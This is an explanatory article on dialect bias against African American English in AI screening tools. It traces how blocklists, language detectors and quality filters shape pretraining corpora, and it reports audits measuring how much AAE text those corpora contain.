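# Dialect bias in AI decision tools and the training data behind it

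## How dialect reaches an AI decision tool

An artificial intelligence system shows dialect bias when it treats people differently because of the dialect they use, even though they say the same thing. This matters most for language models, which learn to predict words from very large amounts of text and which organisations now also use to sort, score and judge what people write. Research has concentrated on African American English. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. The models tested matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials, although no prompt mentioned race.

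Developers build a language model in stages, and bias could enter at any of them. It could come from the web text the model first learns from, or from the labels and human judgments that developers add later. The two sources require different fixes, and testing the finished tool may not show which source the bias came from.

### African American English

A dialect is a variety of a language that a region or social group shares, with its own pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar. Linguists count the standard variety as a dialect too, and they regard the line between a dialect and a language as mostly political. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) gives the example that speakers of different Chinese "dialects" often cannot understand each other, while speakers of Swedish and Norwegian, officially two languages, generally can. The society passed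 the resolution during a public dispute over a Californian school board's plan to take its Black pupils' home dialect into account when teaching them standard English.

The dialect discussed here is African American English (AAE), which some sources call African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language (AAL). Many but by no means all African Americans speak it, some as a native variety and others as a second one, and it differs somewhat by region. It is usually compared with Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach and most edited writing uses. Members of the Linguistic Society of America rejected "slang", "lazy" and "broken English" as descriptions of AAE and called it "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties".

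Three features of AAE grammar recur in work on AI. The best known is habitual "be", which marks something that happens regularly. APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on AAE, part of an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, glosses "Sue be singing" as "Sue usually sings". A reader who takes the sentence for a mistaken form of "Sue is singing" misunderstands it, since it can be true when Sue is not singing at that moment. AAE speakers can also leave out "is" and "are", as in "He nice", a recorded example from ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, an online collection of AAE speech. They do not leave out "am", so "I coming over" is ungrammatical in AAE as well as in SAE. The third feature is negative concord, which marks one negation on several words of the sentence, as in ORAAL's recording "I ain't never had no money no way". It is common in other vernacular dialects of English too.

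Much of a dialect carries over into writing. People who post on social media keep its grammar and often spell words the way they say them, so a program that processes only text can still detect the dialect.

### How people judge a dialect

In 1960, the psychologist Wallace Lambert and three colleagues in Montreal found a way to measure prejudice about speech. They wanted to know how English and French Canadians regarded each other without asking them directly. Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises* reprints their procedure. The researchers translated a passage of philosophical French prose into English and recorded four bilingual men reading both versions, about two and a half minutes each. They added two other men as filler, which made ten recordings, and played them to students in alternating languages. The students were told that there were ten speakers. In this method, called the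 matched guise technique, the speaker and the message stay the same while the language changes, so a difference in the ratings should reflect what listeners think of people who speak that way.

*Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices* (Preston, 1963) describes the scoring. Listeners rated each voice on six-point scales for traits such as intelligence and dependability, and the researchers subtracted the French rating from the English one. A score of +3 on intelligence meant that a listener had rated the same man three points higher when he spoke English. Both groups of students, including the French Canadians, favoured the English voices. The ratings had little to do with the attitudes that individual students reported, and Lambert and his colleagues concluded that the ratings reflected stereotypes shared by the whole community.

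The technique has weaknesses. A person who switches language may also change pitch or pace, so listeners may be reacting to more than the language. Four voices is also a small sample. Preston repeated the experiment with eight speakers and, in nearly every comparison, found almost twice as many significant differences between individual speakers as between languages. Soukup doubts that the disguise matters. The 1960 team offered no direct evidence that students failed to recognise the repeated voices, and when she piloted a similar test in Oman, a man who recognised his own aunt in both recordings still rated her as much less educated when she spoke Baluchi, a minority language there. Hofmann and colleagues used written text, which avoids the problems with voices, when they applied the technique to language models.

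*Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, 1999) examined a decision that, unlike a questionnaire rating, has real consequences: whether a landlord will show a caller an apartment. Baugh, an African American linguist who had grown up in Philadelphia and Los Angeles, could speak AAE, SAE and Chicano English, a variety associated with Mexican Americans. He picked apartments from newspaper advertisements in five places around San Francisco and called each landlord three times, once in each dialect, in random order and at least half an hour apart. Every call opened with the same sentence, and only the dialect, the name he gave and the callback number changed. The researchers counted how often he got an appointment to see the apartment.

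| Place | White share of population, 1990 | Appointments, AAE | Appointments, Chicano English | Appointments, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7% | 79.3% | 61.9% | 57.6% |
| Oakland | 32.5% | 72.0% | 58.3% | 68.7% |
| San Francisco | 53.6% | 63.5% | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| Palo Alto | 84.9% | 48.3% | 31.9% | 63.1% |
| Woodside | 94.7% | 28.7% | 21.8% | 70.1% |

When Baugh used Standard American English (SAE), his success rate was about the same everywhere. When he used African American English (AAE), it fell steadily as the white share of the population rose, and in Woodside it was less than half his SAE rate. In East Palo Alto, though, he did better in AAE than in SAE. The penalty came from particular landlords in particular places, so a single average for the whole Bay Area would have hidden most of it.

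One man made all the calls and knew what the study was for, so he might have exaggerated the accents. To check, the researchers mixed his recordings with those of 20 other speakers and asked 421 Stanford students to guess each speaker's ethnicity and sex. The students identified his AAE voice as intended 84% of the time, his SAE voice 86% and his Chicano English voice 91%, similar to the rates for the other speakers. Listeners can often recognize a dialect from very little speech. In a further test, 50 students in Delaware heard only the word "hello", which lasted less than half a second, and named the right dialect 72% of the time, where guessing would have given 33%. They did worse on AAE, which they identified correctly in only 46% of cases and otherwise mostly mistook for SAE.

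The study could not establish where the landlords had picked up their views, though that may not matter much to a court. The same question about a language model can be answered, at least in principle, because the text it learned from exists and someone could examine it.

### From web page to screening tool

If someone writes "She be working late" on a public forum, several steps determine whether and how that sentence affects a later decision about a job applicant.

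A crawler, a program that follows links and copies pages, may collect the post along with billions of others. Developers commonly filter these pages with a blocklist, which drops any page that contains a listed word, or a quality filter, which scores pages by their similarity to text assumed to be good and discards those that score low. If the post gets through, it becomes part of the pretraining corpus, the text from which the model first learns.

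Another program, the tokenizer, then splits the text into the units that the model processes. It keeps common words whole and breaks up rarer forms. In an example from *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), the tokenizer may keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into three pieces.

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in the corpus, and training adjusts it to make the token that actually follows more likely. Nobody tells the model what African American English (AAE) is or who speaks it. But if certain forms tend to occur near certain words, the model learns to predict those words after those forms. It can learn to predict insults this way, just as it learns to predict verb endings.

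After its initial training, a language model is good at continuing text but not yet of much use as a product. Developers can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, usually labelled dataset for one task. For a chatbot, they typically also use human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then use the reward model's scores to guide the language model's further training.

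An organisation that wants to screen people can turn a language model into a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, in two ways. It can collect a few thousand posts or applications, have staff mark them as acceptable or not, and fine-tune the model on those marks. Or it can give a finished chatbot the applicant's writing and ask it to rate the applicant from one to ten. Prompting is cheaper, and because it uses no labels for the task, any bias the tool shows must come from the underlying model or the wording of the prompt, not from biased labels.

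An applicant's dialect can reach an AI decision tool through their social media posts, even if they never mention race. Hofmann and colleagues point to personnel software that already analyses such posts, and *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, from UChicago News, gives the same case as an example of how an employer could end up discriminating against AAE speakers.

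### Three explanations of a dialect gap

A dialect gap is a difference in a tool's output when the same content is expressed in different dialects. For example, a screening tool might score the AAE version of an answer lower than the SAE version. Such a gap has at least three possible causes, which can occur together.

The training corpus may have contained too little AAE. A model trained on few examples of habitual "be" will predict it poorly and may misinterpret it, which may lead a decision tool to mark down an answer that uses it. On this account, AAE speakers face the same problem as speakers of a small language, and the obvious remedy is to add more AAE text.

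The corpus may instead have held the wrong kind of AAE. Some of what looks like the dialect online is parody by outsiders, which linguists call Mock Ebonics, and a model trained on parody learns the parodists' opinion of the people they imitate. More text of that sort would make the bias worse. Hofmann and colleagues favour an explanation along these lines. Since the web is also full of open racism, their explanation has to account for why the models they tested showed far less overt bias, which appears when a prompt names a group, than covert bias, which dialect alone triggers. They argue that developers know about open racism and remove much of it through filtering and human feedback, whereas nobody had taken steps against the covert kind. The argument is reasonable, but they tested models and did not trace the prejudice to particular texts in a corpus.

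The third possibility is that the bias enters after pretraining. If the people who label posts as offensive misjudge AAE, a classifier trained on their labels will copy the misjudgment, however balanced the corpus was. Human feedback could pass on similar misjudgments through the reward model. The evidence on reward models is mixed. Yang found that they gave higher values to isolated tokens found only in AAE than to those found only in SAE, but penalised whole AAE passages by an amount that varied with the task and the model.

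It is tempting to treat poor understanding and prejudice as one fault, on the theory that a model which knew the dialect better would also judge its speakers more fairly. They are different quantities. Researchers often measure understanding by perplexity, which shows how badly the words of a text surprise the model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token *t* | the tokens before it) )

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. To measure prejudice, researchers compare the probability the model gives to a word such as "lazy" as a description of the writer after a text in AAE with the probability it gives after a text in SAE. A model can have low perplexity on an AAE text and still give "lazy" a high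 probability after it.

Hofmann and colleagues found that as models grew larger, they predicted African American English (AAE) text better, as measured by lower perplexity, but showed more covert prejudice against its speakers. Within the GPT2, RoBERTa and T5 families, the versions they compared had learned from the same data and differed only in size, so the larger ones cannot have improved by seeing more AAE text. A larger model may absorb more of whatever its training data contains, including both the grammar of AAE and contempt for its speakers. That fits the explanation that the bias comes from negative associations in the data better than the explanation that it comes from a shortage of AAE text, though it does not prove it.

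Yang used a small model to measure how close tweets in African American English (AAE) were in meaning to human rewrites in Standard American English. The pairs scored 0.92 on average, compared with about 0.41 for unrelated texts. Yet when Yang gave current models, including GPT-5.5, the same reasoning problems in both dialects, every model family did worse on the AAE versions. The similarity scores come from a single model that wasn't tested on the problems, so they cannot show that the tested models understood each sentence. But they do make it less plausible that the gap comes from AAE wording that no model can understand.

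An auditor who submits matched AAE and SAE answers to a finished tool and gets different scores learns that the tool responds to dialect, as Baugh learned that landlords in Woodside did. She does not learn why, because scarce text, mocking text and bad labels could each have produced the same scores. An outcome audit, which compares a tool's selection or error rates between groups without examining how it was made, tells her less because it does not separate dialect from other differences between applicants. A researcher who studies the corpus may find a corpus skew, meaning a difference between dialects in how much text there is, where it comes from or what people say around it, but still not know whether the skew affects any tool. To connect the two, he needs evidence for bias transfer, the claim that bias in a pretrained model carries over to the tools built on it. It therefore matters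 whether a method of auditing dialect bias can reveal a corpus skew or only what the tool does.

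## How word lists and quality filters remove dialect text

Filtering is one of the few steps in model building where researchers can measure how a corpus becomes skewed. They can count the pages in each dialect before and after a filter runs on the same crawl, and any change must come from the filter. But this requires the unfiltered pages, which developers seldom publish, and an automated way to recognise African American English (AAE), since nobody could read hundreds of millions of pages.

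### The C4 blocklist

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is the training text for T5, one of the model families that Hofmann and colleagues later tested for covert bias. It began as the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. C4's makers deleted lines that did not end in a punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. They also applied a blocklist, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

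The list was originally made to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. A mistaken match there removes one suggestion, but in a corpus it removes a whole page. The list contains "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. One is a racial slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves, but the program that applies the list cannot take into account who is speaking.

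Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist and compared the results.

| Version of the corpus | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4 with all filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. By these figures, removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and surviving pages about 430. This difference is expected, since a single listed word is enough to remove a page and a longer page has more chances to contain one.

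Much of what the list removed was harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The researchers also read a sample of deleted pages that contained the word "gay" and found that 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

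They then estimated the dialect of every page. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in AAE and 32% of those in what they call Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest. An AAE page was almost seven times as likely to be removed as a White-aligned one.

The blocklist explains only a small part of why C4 contains so little AAE. Only 0.07% of the pages in the finished corpus counted as AAE, and the removal rate implies that the share was about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied. The rest of the shortage must come from the web itself, the crawl or the other cleaning rules. Those rules removed 86% of the tokens, and the dialect comparison did not cover them. For instance, a rule that lines must end in punctuation probably keeps more of a newspaper article than of a forum post.

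### A dialect classifier made from tweets and census data

All these percentages depend on the program that assigned the dialects. Dodge and colleagues considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to work out who wrote each page, so they classified the language instead, using the dialect classifier that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built for tweets.

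Blodgett, a computer scientist, and her two co-authors used the places people tweeted from as a rough substitute for dialect labels, because they had no large collection of tweets that linguists had labelled. They started with an archive of 16 billion messages sent in 2013 and took the 90 million whose coordinates fell within a US census blockgroup, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. To keep ordinary conversation, they discarded retweets, messages with links or several hashtags, and everything by people with 1,000 or more followers. That left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million people. For each person, they averaged the census percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents over all the places that person had tweeted from.

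Where people live does not settle how they write, and the same person may write differently from one tweet to the next. The model therefore treats each tweet as a mixture. It has four categories, one for each census group, and assigns every word in a tweet to one of them. The chance that a word belongs to category *k* is proportional to

(how common the word is in *k*) × (other words in the tweet assigned to *k* + 10 × share of *k* in the author's neighbourhoods)

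The program went through all 586 million words 300 times, reassigning each word and updating the frequencies. A spelling such as "iont", for "I don't", which occurs mostly in tweets from Black neighbourhoods, ends up in the Black-aligned category, and other words from the same tweets then become more likely to be assigned there too. The number 10 controls how much the neighbourhood counts. Since the tweets averaged about nine words, an author's location counted roughly as much as all the words in the tweet. A later paper on the same corpus, *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), notes that a message can get a high AAE score either from its author's location or from its own words.

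The method works fairly well on tweets. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to AAE pronunciation, and all but one, "brotha", were at least as common in the Black-aligned category as elsewhere. They also compared tweets by people who wrote mainly in Black-aligned words with tweets by people who wrote mainly in white-aligned words. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as frequent in the Black-aligned set. This is a good independent check because the model processed only single words and so could not have selected the tweets for their grammar.

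A web page comes without an author's location, so the classifier uses only the words, and it ignores their order. Every English speaker uses the four words in "She be working late," so a page with AAE grammar and standard spelling may count as White-aligned. A long article that quotes AAE speakers extensively may also count as White-aligned, because Dodge and colleagues assigned each page only its most probable dialect.

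The classifier can also err in the other direction, which affects the 42% figure. Blodgett and colleagues found that the strongly Black-aligned words included internet abbreviations and disguised spellings of swear words. If coarse vocabulary makes the classifier more likely to label a page as AAE, and the blocklist deletes pages for coarse vocabulary, then part of the high removal rate comes from how dialect was measured. AAE pages with no listed words may have survived far more often but been classified as White-aligned. The gap between 42% and 6.2% is wide enough that there is probably a real difference, but these figures are not a reliable measure of its exact size.

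The Hispanic figure is even less reliable, because the classifier's builders were unsure what it had learned in the Hispanic and Asian categories and left both out of their own analysis. Spanish words, for example, had ended up in the Asian category along with other foreign languages. Researchers have since measured how often the AAE label is right in training corpora, and the next section gives those results with the corpus counts.

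Language detectors can also remove dialect text, even if nobody disapproves of the dialect, because they learned English from standard text. Nearly every pipeline for an English model includes one. Blodgett and colleagues found that the detectors they tried mistook AAE for a foreign language more often than they did white-aligned English. langid.py, a popular open-source detector, classified 13.2% of the tweets in the Black-aligned set as non-English, against 7.6% in the white-aligned set. The researchers read 300 of the tweets that langid.py and Twitter's own detector had rejected, and only three were clearly in another language. The loss in a web corpus may be smaller, because detectors are more accurate on a full page than on nine words, and C4's makers used a different program.

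### A filter that looks for good writing

Quality filters remove much more text than blocklists do. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters over web text that mentioned people listed in the database Wikidata. C4's blocklist removed 1.6% to 4.2% of the mentions, depending on the gender and origin of the people named. Two quality filters removed 11% to 45%.

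The best-known quality filter is the one OpenAI built for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes it in an appendix, but OpenAI released neither the filter nor the data. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt it from the description in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*.

The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to distinguish good text from ordinary text. The good examples were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a large collection of electronic books, and OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from popular Reddit posts. The ordinary examples were 240 million words of unfiltered Common Crawl. The model gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words, then converts the sum of the weights into an estimated probability that a page belongs with the good examples. It correctly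 classified 91.7% of the text it had not been trained on.

A page's quality score depends mostly on which examples the filter uses. In OpenWebText, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents, and the largest sources are the BBC, the Guardian and the big American newspapers. A page scores well if its words and word pairs resemble those in these news outlets.

To find out whose writing the filter scores highly, Gururangan and colleagues used it to score 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They chose school newspapers because these are one kind of text written by many different people, and a school's address links its paper to census data. For the 968 schools with sufficient data, they ran a regression to estimate how the average score changes with one trait while the others stay fixed.

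| Trait of the school or its area | Estimated change in average score (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −0.069 |
| Share of adults with a degree, 100% instead of 0% | +0.059 |
| Median home value doubled | +0.010 |
| Number of students doubled | +0.006 |
| Public instead of private school | +0.015 |

Papers from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban places scored higher. Each trait has a modest effect, and together the traits in the regression account for only 14% of the variation between schools.

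An article's topic made far more difference. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, those on Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those on food, and sports pieces 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5.

The filter's scores did not track other measures of quality. Articles from unreliable news sites scored as well as those from reliable ones, and poems and plays by Pulitzer Prize winners scored lower than fan fiction. Among 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test, the filter's score was barely related to the examiners' marks but depended heavily on the set question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while essays on whether it is best to travel in a group averaged 0.05.

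Gururangan and colleagues did not measure dialect, and school newspapers are mostly in edited Standard American English (SAE), whoever writes them. When they added the schools' racial make-up to the regression, the share of Black students had no significant effect. This is evidence against a penalty for Black authors as such, at least in this kind of writing, but it tells us very little about how the filter treats AAE. Unlike the dialect classifier, the filter weighs pairs of words, so it can respond to "she be" or "he nice", which must be rare in Wikipedia and the Guardian. The 5-point drop for "I" and "you" also suggests that the filter gives low scores to conversation, where most written AAE occurs.

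*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), however, found that quality filters favoured individuals' pages over those of organisations. It tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page, and individuals' pages did better under every one. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors and individuals write more casually. One widely used set of rules, from the language model Gopher, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. Individuals' pages may have done better because many company pages are little more than lists of products, while even casual blogs are written in sentences.

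Subject matter again had the largest effect on which pages were removed. When Lucy and colleagues used a close copy of the GPT-3 filter to drop the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, 33% of home inspectors' pages were removed. When they kept only the top tenth, 38% of news correspondents' pages remained. They did not examine race or dialect, and they had first discarded every page that a language detector rated unlikely to be English, so some dialect text may already have been missing. The claim that GPT-3's filter removes AAE is therefore still an inference from the text it was built to prefer. The next section describes a direct test of 16 newer filters on AAE text.

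### How a small difference in score becomes a large one

OpenAI did not simply keep every page above a certain score. It wanted mostly high scorers but also some pages unlike its reference texts, so it left the decision partly to chance. The GPT-3 paper gives the rule as a line of code: draw a random number from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9, and keep the page if the number exceeds 1 minus the page's score. The function in that code draws from a version of the distribution that starts at zero, in which a number exceeds *x* with probability (1 + *x*)⁻⁹. Substituting 1 − *s* for *x*, where *s* is the score, gives

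chance of keeping a page = (2 − *s*)⁻⁹

| Score | Chance of keeping the page | Pages kept out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42% | 4,241 |
| 0.7 | 9.4% | 943 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 260 |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 84 |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 31 |

A page that scores 0.9 is 16 times as likely to enter the corpus as one that scores 0.5, and 137 times as likely as one that scores 0.1. Among the school articles, a news item about Colin Kaepernick, the football player who knelt during the national anthem, scored 0.99 and would have had a 91% chance of entering the corpus. A profile of a graduating senior, who advised younger students to drink coffee and "turn in your dang work", scored 0.001 and would have had a 0.2% chance.

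The rule also magnifies the modest effects in the school regression. Suppose that pages from an entirely urban county score 0.50 and otherwise similar pages from an entirely rural one score 0.43, the gap the regression estimates. The rule keeps 2.6% of the urban pages and 1.7% of the rural ones. If the two counties had equal numbers of pages in the crawl, the rural county would supply only 40% of the pages kept. Real scores vary widely around their averages, so the true figure would depend on the spread. Likewise, if AAE pages scored a few points lower than SAE pages on average, the corpus could lose a good deal more of them than the small gap in scores would lead one to expect.

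The rule removes more pages when its parameter is higher. *The Pile* (2021), a public corpus whose developers used the same rule with their own classifier, lists the results for several values. A parameter of 9 would have kept 6% of their pages. They chose 3, which kept 24%, because that gave them the amount of text they needed. With a parameter of 3, a page that scores 0.9 is two and a half times as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.5, compared with 16 times as likely with a parameter of 9. So a decision about the size of a corpus also determines how strongly the filter favors high-scoring pages, even if nobody considers dialect when making it.

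### Would people remove the same text?

The audit *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) tested four pretraining filters, including C4's blocklist, and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content. The test sentences came from Common Crawl and mentioned a gender or a region of origin. Two linguistics students read 500 of them and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails had flagged.

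Those percentages probably make the systems look worse than they are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose many of the sentences for the systems' disagreement on them. Two readers is also a very small panel, although they agreed on 85% of the sentences. Some errors are obvious without a larger panel. For example, one filter, a toxicity classifier, flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts.

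The same audit found that the filters treated groups unequally. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of those that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men.

Stranisci and colleagues looked at which groups a sentence mentions, not at how its author writes, so their results are not direct evidence about dialect. Their data include a newspaper sentence about a Black singer but not an AAE speaker's remark about the weather. They did find that the blocklist often removes sentences that people consider harmless, which makes it more plausible that much of the AAE text it removed from C4 was harmless too.

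### The case for filtering

Developers have good reasons to filter. A raw crawl is full of privacy notices, stray computer code, pornography and hate speech. Brown and colleagues found that lightly filtered web text tended to be of lower quality than curated collections, and that their selection rule improved GPT-3's predictions on a range of texts from outside its training data. They do not say what those texts were, and if they were mostly edited prose, we could learn nothing about AAE from the improvement. Gururangan and colleagues criticize filtering but accept that some selection is unavoidable, since nobody can collect a random sample of everything people write.

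Removing parody and abuse from training data should help AAE speakers if, as Hofmann and colleagues suspect, models learn contempt for the dialect from such text. But word lists are poorly suited to this because they can miss a mocking imitation of AAE that contains no listed words and remove a friendly conversation between two AAE speakers that contains several. A blocklist could therefore make the dialect scarcer in a corpus while leaving the parody in place. Nobody has measured whether C4's blocklist had this effect, because Dodge and colleagues counted AAE pages without distinguishing speakers from imitators. They recommend not using blocklists to filter web corpora at all.

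Quality filters do not reliably remove harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that a quality filter trained on OpenWebText discarded 45% of their sentences but kept 69% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. Very strict filtering can also make models worse at later tasks. Gururangan and colleagues report this result for the most aggressive filtering in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), which describes training a series of models on text filtered at different strengths.

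### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Recent pipelines still use word lists, though not always in the same way. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a language model's training data in detail, describes a starting pool of 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. The model's developers checked web addresses for banned words, but not the text itself. One swear word therefore no longer removes an AAE speaker's blog post, but a banned word in a site's address removes everything on the site. This and other rule-based filters removed 76% of the pool. A language detector then removed a further 2.5%, using a threshold of 65%, compared with 99% for C4. The lower threshold should spare more dialect text, but the detector still removed over six billion documents, and the earlier results on tweets suggest that some of them may have been in English.

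*MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes how the developers of a Turkish model released in August 2026 checked what their filters discarded. They combined rules from C4 and Gopher with a classifier that graded pages for quality, and at first they kept only grades 3 to 5. Most of the grade 2 pages they examined were genuine news, recipes and stock market reports. Some words associated with gambling and advertising had produced false matches. For example, "bet" is also the beginning of "Betondan", Turkish for "from concrete". The developers then lowered the threshold and restored those pages. Their check was about subject matter, but a developer could check for lost dialect text by having speakers of the dialect read a sample of rejected pages.

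For most commercial models, outsiders cannot tell whether word lists or quality filters removed dialect text from the training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models, the latest from the end of 2024, and found that developers had become less open about filtering over time. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention any filtering of harmful content from the training data. Dodge and colleagues could measure what C4's blocklist removed because its makers had published the scripts for rebuilding the corpus, and running them still cost thousands of dollars.

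## What twelve training corpora contain in African American English

Dodge and colleagues measured the African American English (AAE) in one corpus. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) did the same for twelve publicly available corpora in *Data Caricatures*, then asked AAE speakers to read some of the documents the computer had identified as AAE. The readers found no features of AAE in most of those documents, which makes the counts less reliable.

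### The share in each corpus

The researchers used the dialect classifier, which estimates a text's dialect from its individual words, to count every document for which AAE was the most probable label. They processed eight corpora in full. The other four have more than three billion documents each, so the researchers took a random 250 gigabytes of each.

| Corpus | A model trained on it | Documents | Share labelled AAE |
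|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | – | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |
| Dolma | OLMo | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon | 968 million | 0.12% |
| The Pile | GPT-J | 140 million | 0.08% |
| C4 | T5 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| Dolmino | OLMo 2 | 165 million | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | – | 48.6 billion | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | OLMo 2 | 3.1 billion | 0.02% |
| OpenWebText | RoBERTa | 8 million | 0.01% |
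| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | DCLM-Baseline | 3.2 billion | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | OpenLlama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | – | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |

Even the highest share is below two documents in a thousand. The figure for C4 matches the earlier one from Dodge and colleagues, who also labelled 97.8% of that corpus White-aligned and 0.09% Hispanic-aligned. The share in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a model has rated as educational, is nine documents in a million. Deas and colleagues treated FineWeb-Edu as a baseline, so their reported range starts at RedPajama's 0.007%.

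The shares for the sampled corpora are rough. The published share for RedPajama-v2 is 0.18%, but the classifier labelled 684,099 of the 176 million sampled documents as AAE, which is 0.39%. The published numbers for Olmo-mix are inconsistent in the same way. Neither discrepancy changes the overall finding, since 0.39% is still a very small share.

### How often the label is right

Three people read 1,054 texts from C4, some from the finished corpus and some from the version without the blocklist. All three described themselves as native speakers of AAE and had studied linguistics or computational linguistics. They judged, among other things, whether each text contained recognisable features of AAE. Deas and colleagues report the results in bands, according to the probability that the classifier had given to AAE. The last column is the rate in each band multiplied by the number of C4 documents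 in that band.

| Probability of AAE | C4 documents | Share with AAE features, according to the readers | Implied documents with AAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% | 18,743 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% | 4,687 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% | 1,585 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% | 285 |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% | 28 |
| All bands | 60,204 | 42.1% | 25,328 |

About 25,000 documents out of 365 million is 0.007% of C4, a tenth of the share in the first table.

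That figure underestimates the total AAE in the corpus. The first table counts 280,604 C4 documents as AAE, but the bands cover only 60,204 of them. In the other 220,000, AAE was the most probable of the classifier's four labels but had a probability below one half, and the published rates do not cover them. The share would be 0.03% if 42% of those documents also contained AAE features, and 0.067% if all of them did. The classifier also misses some AAE altogether, and nobody has counted how much.

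The readers found that the label was right less often when the classifier gave it a higher probability. Deas and colleagues suspect that the highest scores go to pages that repeat a few telling words, such as abbreviations in search terms or the names of musicians. A list of rappers in RedPajama, from Wiz Khalifa to Lil Baby, scored 0.80, as did a block of computer code in Olmo-mix that was mostly rows of hash marks. Another text resembled AAE but was in Hawaiian Creole.

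This matters for other research because many studies count a text as AAE only if its estimated probability of being AAE is at least 0.8. The stricter threshold is meant as a precaution, but about a thousand documents in C4 meet it, and based on the readers' rates, only 30% of those have any AAE features.

### Speakers, imitators and machines

The readers also judged who had written the texts. Of the C4 texts in which they found AAE features, they thought 51% were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker, and that 70% of those had no human author. Overall, roughly half of the C4 texts with AAE features seemed to come from native speakers, 36% from machines, and 15% from people imitating the dialect. The imitations included corporate social media posts, one with the line "Ball out by clicking the link below."

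Some of the 36% may be genuine, because readers can misjudge real AAE. In data from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023), annotators judged 21% of human-written AAE texts to be unnatural or probably not human.

The readers in Deas and colleagues' study judged that 24.5% of the C4 texts reinforced stereotypes of AAE or its speakers, and that 28.9% would be inappropriate for a language model to generate. In the version of C4 without the blocklist, the figures were 40.7% and 48.1%. The blocklist therefore seems to have removed demeaning text at a higher rate than other AAE text.

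How far to trust these percentages depends on whether the readers agreed with each other. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two people would reach by guessing:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

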